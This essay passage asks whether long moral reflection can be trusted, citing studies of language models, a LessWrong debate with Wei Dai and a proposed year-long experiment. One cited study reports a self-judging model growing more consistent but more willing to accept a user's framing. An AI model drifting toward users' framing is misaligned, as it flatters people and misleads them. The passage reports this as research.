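Researchers like to measure consistency because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but a thinker can become more consistent without becoming wiser. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model also judged its own arguments, and the training rewarded it for producing arguments like the ones it judged best.

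After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. The model would have passed one of the tests above more often. But it also became more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before.

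The training is more like years of practice at arguing than longer thought about one question. It is still a reason for caution about extrapolation proposals, because an emulation working alone would also have to judge her own arguments. Unlike with the fables, she would have no reference answers to check against for most moral questions.

The best evidence that values stay stable comes from *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's answers, and decided when to stop. Across 54 runs, the prompts kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in one run that lasted 101 rounds. However, the study measured only what the prompts stated, and the models' weights never changed, which may be why the same values kept reappearing. The two Claude models stopped on their own in every run,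 but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. If a procedure ends when the thinker sees no need for further changes, its length may therefore depend mostly on the thinker's habits.

Language models are also an uncertain guide to human reflection. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models gave nearly the same kind of moral reasoning whatever the dilemma, whereas people's reasoning varies with the subject. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed how confidently models expressed their judgments. People are also sensitive to such changes, and whether models are more so is unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

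### Whether careful philosophy has helped

Historical cases cover longer periods of reflection than laboratory studies do, but people disagree about what they show. In a recent exchange under posts by Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI on LessWrong, a critic argued that intellectuals are especially likely to commit too early to one system of values. The critic's examples were communism, libertarianism and religion, which elites have often embraced more fervently than ordinary people who nominally shared their beliefs. The critic suggested that the world might be better off with less philosophy, just as it might be safer without the technology to redirect asteroids.

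Dai replied that the critic was confusing careful philosophy with the loose reasoning that has usually passed for it. He blamed social Darwinism, revolutions based on flawed ideologies, and AI laboratories racing one another to save the world on a lack of care. He credited careful thought with exposing the mistake of inferring what is good from what is natural, and with showing AI researchers that human values are complex and uncertain, so that they now rarely propose giving an AI the one true morality.

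He acknowledged that there may be a "valley" in which a little skill at reasoning makes people worse off before more skill makes them better off. If so, a short period of reflection could do harm even though a longer one would help, and an experiment that stopped before the improvement would be misleading.

The critic's best point is that Dai's argument relies too heavily on the word "careful". If every thinker who reached a terrible conclusion is counted as careless, careful thinking can never fail. Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham were both careful by most standards and had decades to reflect, yet Bentham argued that the law should not punish sex between men, while Kant considered it a grave crime against nature.

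In a fairer comparison, historians would rate how carefully past thinkers reasoned, using passages with the conclusions hidden, and only then look at the positions those thinkers took on questions such as slavery. Without a comparison like this, both sides can choose examples that suit them. Dai's examples make it plausible that careful thought has sometimes prevented bad moral conclusions, but they don't show that it usually does.

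### From two minutes to a century

A century of reflection, at eight hours a day and 300 days a year, comes to 240,000 hours, about seven million times the two minutes that Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people. If short reflection doesn't reduce an error, longer reflection still might, because a person with even a month, which nobody in the trolley experiments had, could learn about the error, read what others think and design a check against it.

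Value drift has the opposite problem, because it could be invisible in a short experiment and enormous in a long one. Suppose 100 hours of thought moves a woman's values by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. No ordinary experiment would detect this. A century is 2,400 times as long. As in the earlier model, random drift grows with the square root of the time, so after a century it would be about

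0.2 × √2,400 ≈ 10 points.

If the drift always went the same way, she would move from the middle of the scale to the end in just over ten years. Failing to find drift in the laboratory is therefore very weak evidence that a century of thinking would be safe.

An experiment lasting a year could narrow this gap. Each volunteer would consider ten unrelated moral questions, such as how much animals matter or what people owe to future generations. For each question, the researchers would randomly choose which side's arguments the volunteer read first. Half of the volunteers would spend five minutes on each question, and the other half would spend ten hours on each. Ten hours per question is about two hours a week over the year, which should be little enough that mental fatigue wouldn't affect the results much. The first group would spend the rest of its hours on something just as demanding, such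 as statistics, so that both groups worked equally hard.

The main measure would be the order gap, the difference between the average answers of people who read one side first and people who read the other side first. Suppose the gap is 10 points after five minutes, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. There are four combinations of thinking time and order. With *n* answers in each, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the short group's gap and the long group's gap is

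25 × √(4/n) = 50/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting that longer thinking halved the gap, this has to be about 1.8 points, which requires roughly 780 answers per combination, or 3,100 in all. Since each volunteer answers ten questions, about 310 volunteers would be enough if their answers to different questions were mostly independent. The researchers should count everyone who started, including those who gave up, to avoid repeating the mistake in the original study of hurried giving.

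Before starting, the volunteers would write down what would persuade them they had been wrong and what kinds of change they would regret. At the end, judges who didn't know which group a volunteer was in would compare any changes with these notes. Nobody can foresee every good argument, so the notes would be imperfect, but they would be harder to reinterpret than a memory. The researchers would question everyone again some weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that a shift in moral views that soon fades is hard to distinguish from people saying what they think others want to hear.

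If the order gap shrank greatly in the long group, and the volunteers' notes explained most of the changes, the neutrality claim would have passed a serious test, at least for a span of 100 hours. If people changed in ways their notes didn't explain, the researchers could ask them whether they had found something worth caring about, as Bill did with music, and what they could point to in support.

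A third group that spent one hour on each question would show whether the benefit was still growing. Suppose the gap fell from 10 points after five minutes to 6 after an hour, and stayed at 6 after ten hours. More of the same thinking would then be unlikely to close the gap, and the designers of an extrapolation procedure would do better to have people read the arguments in several different orders than to give them more time.
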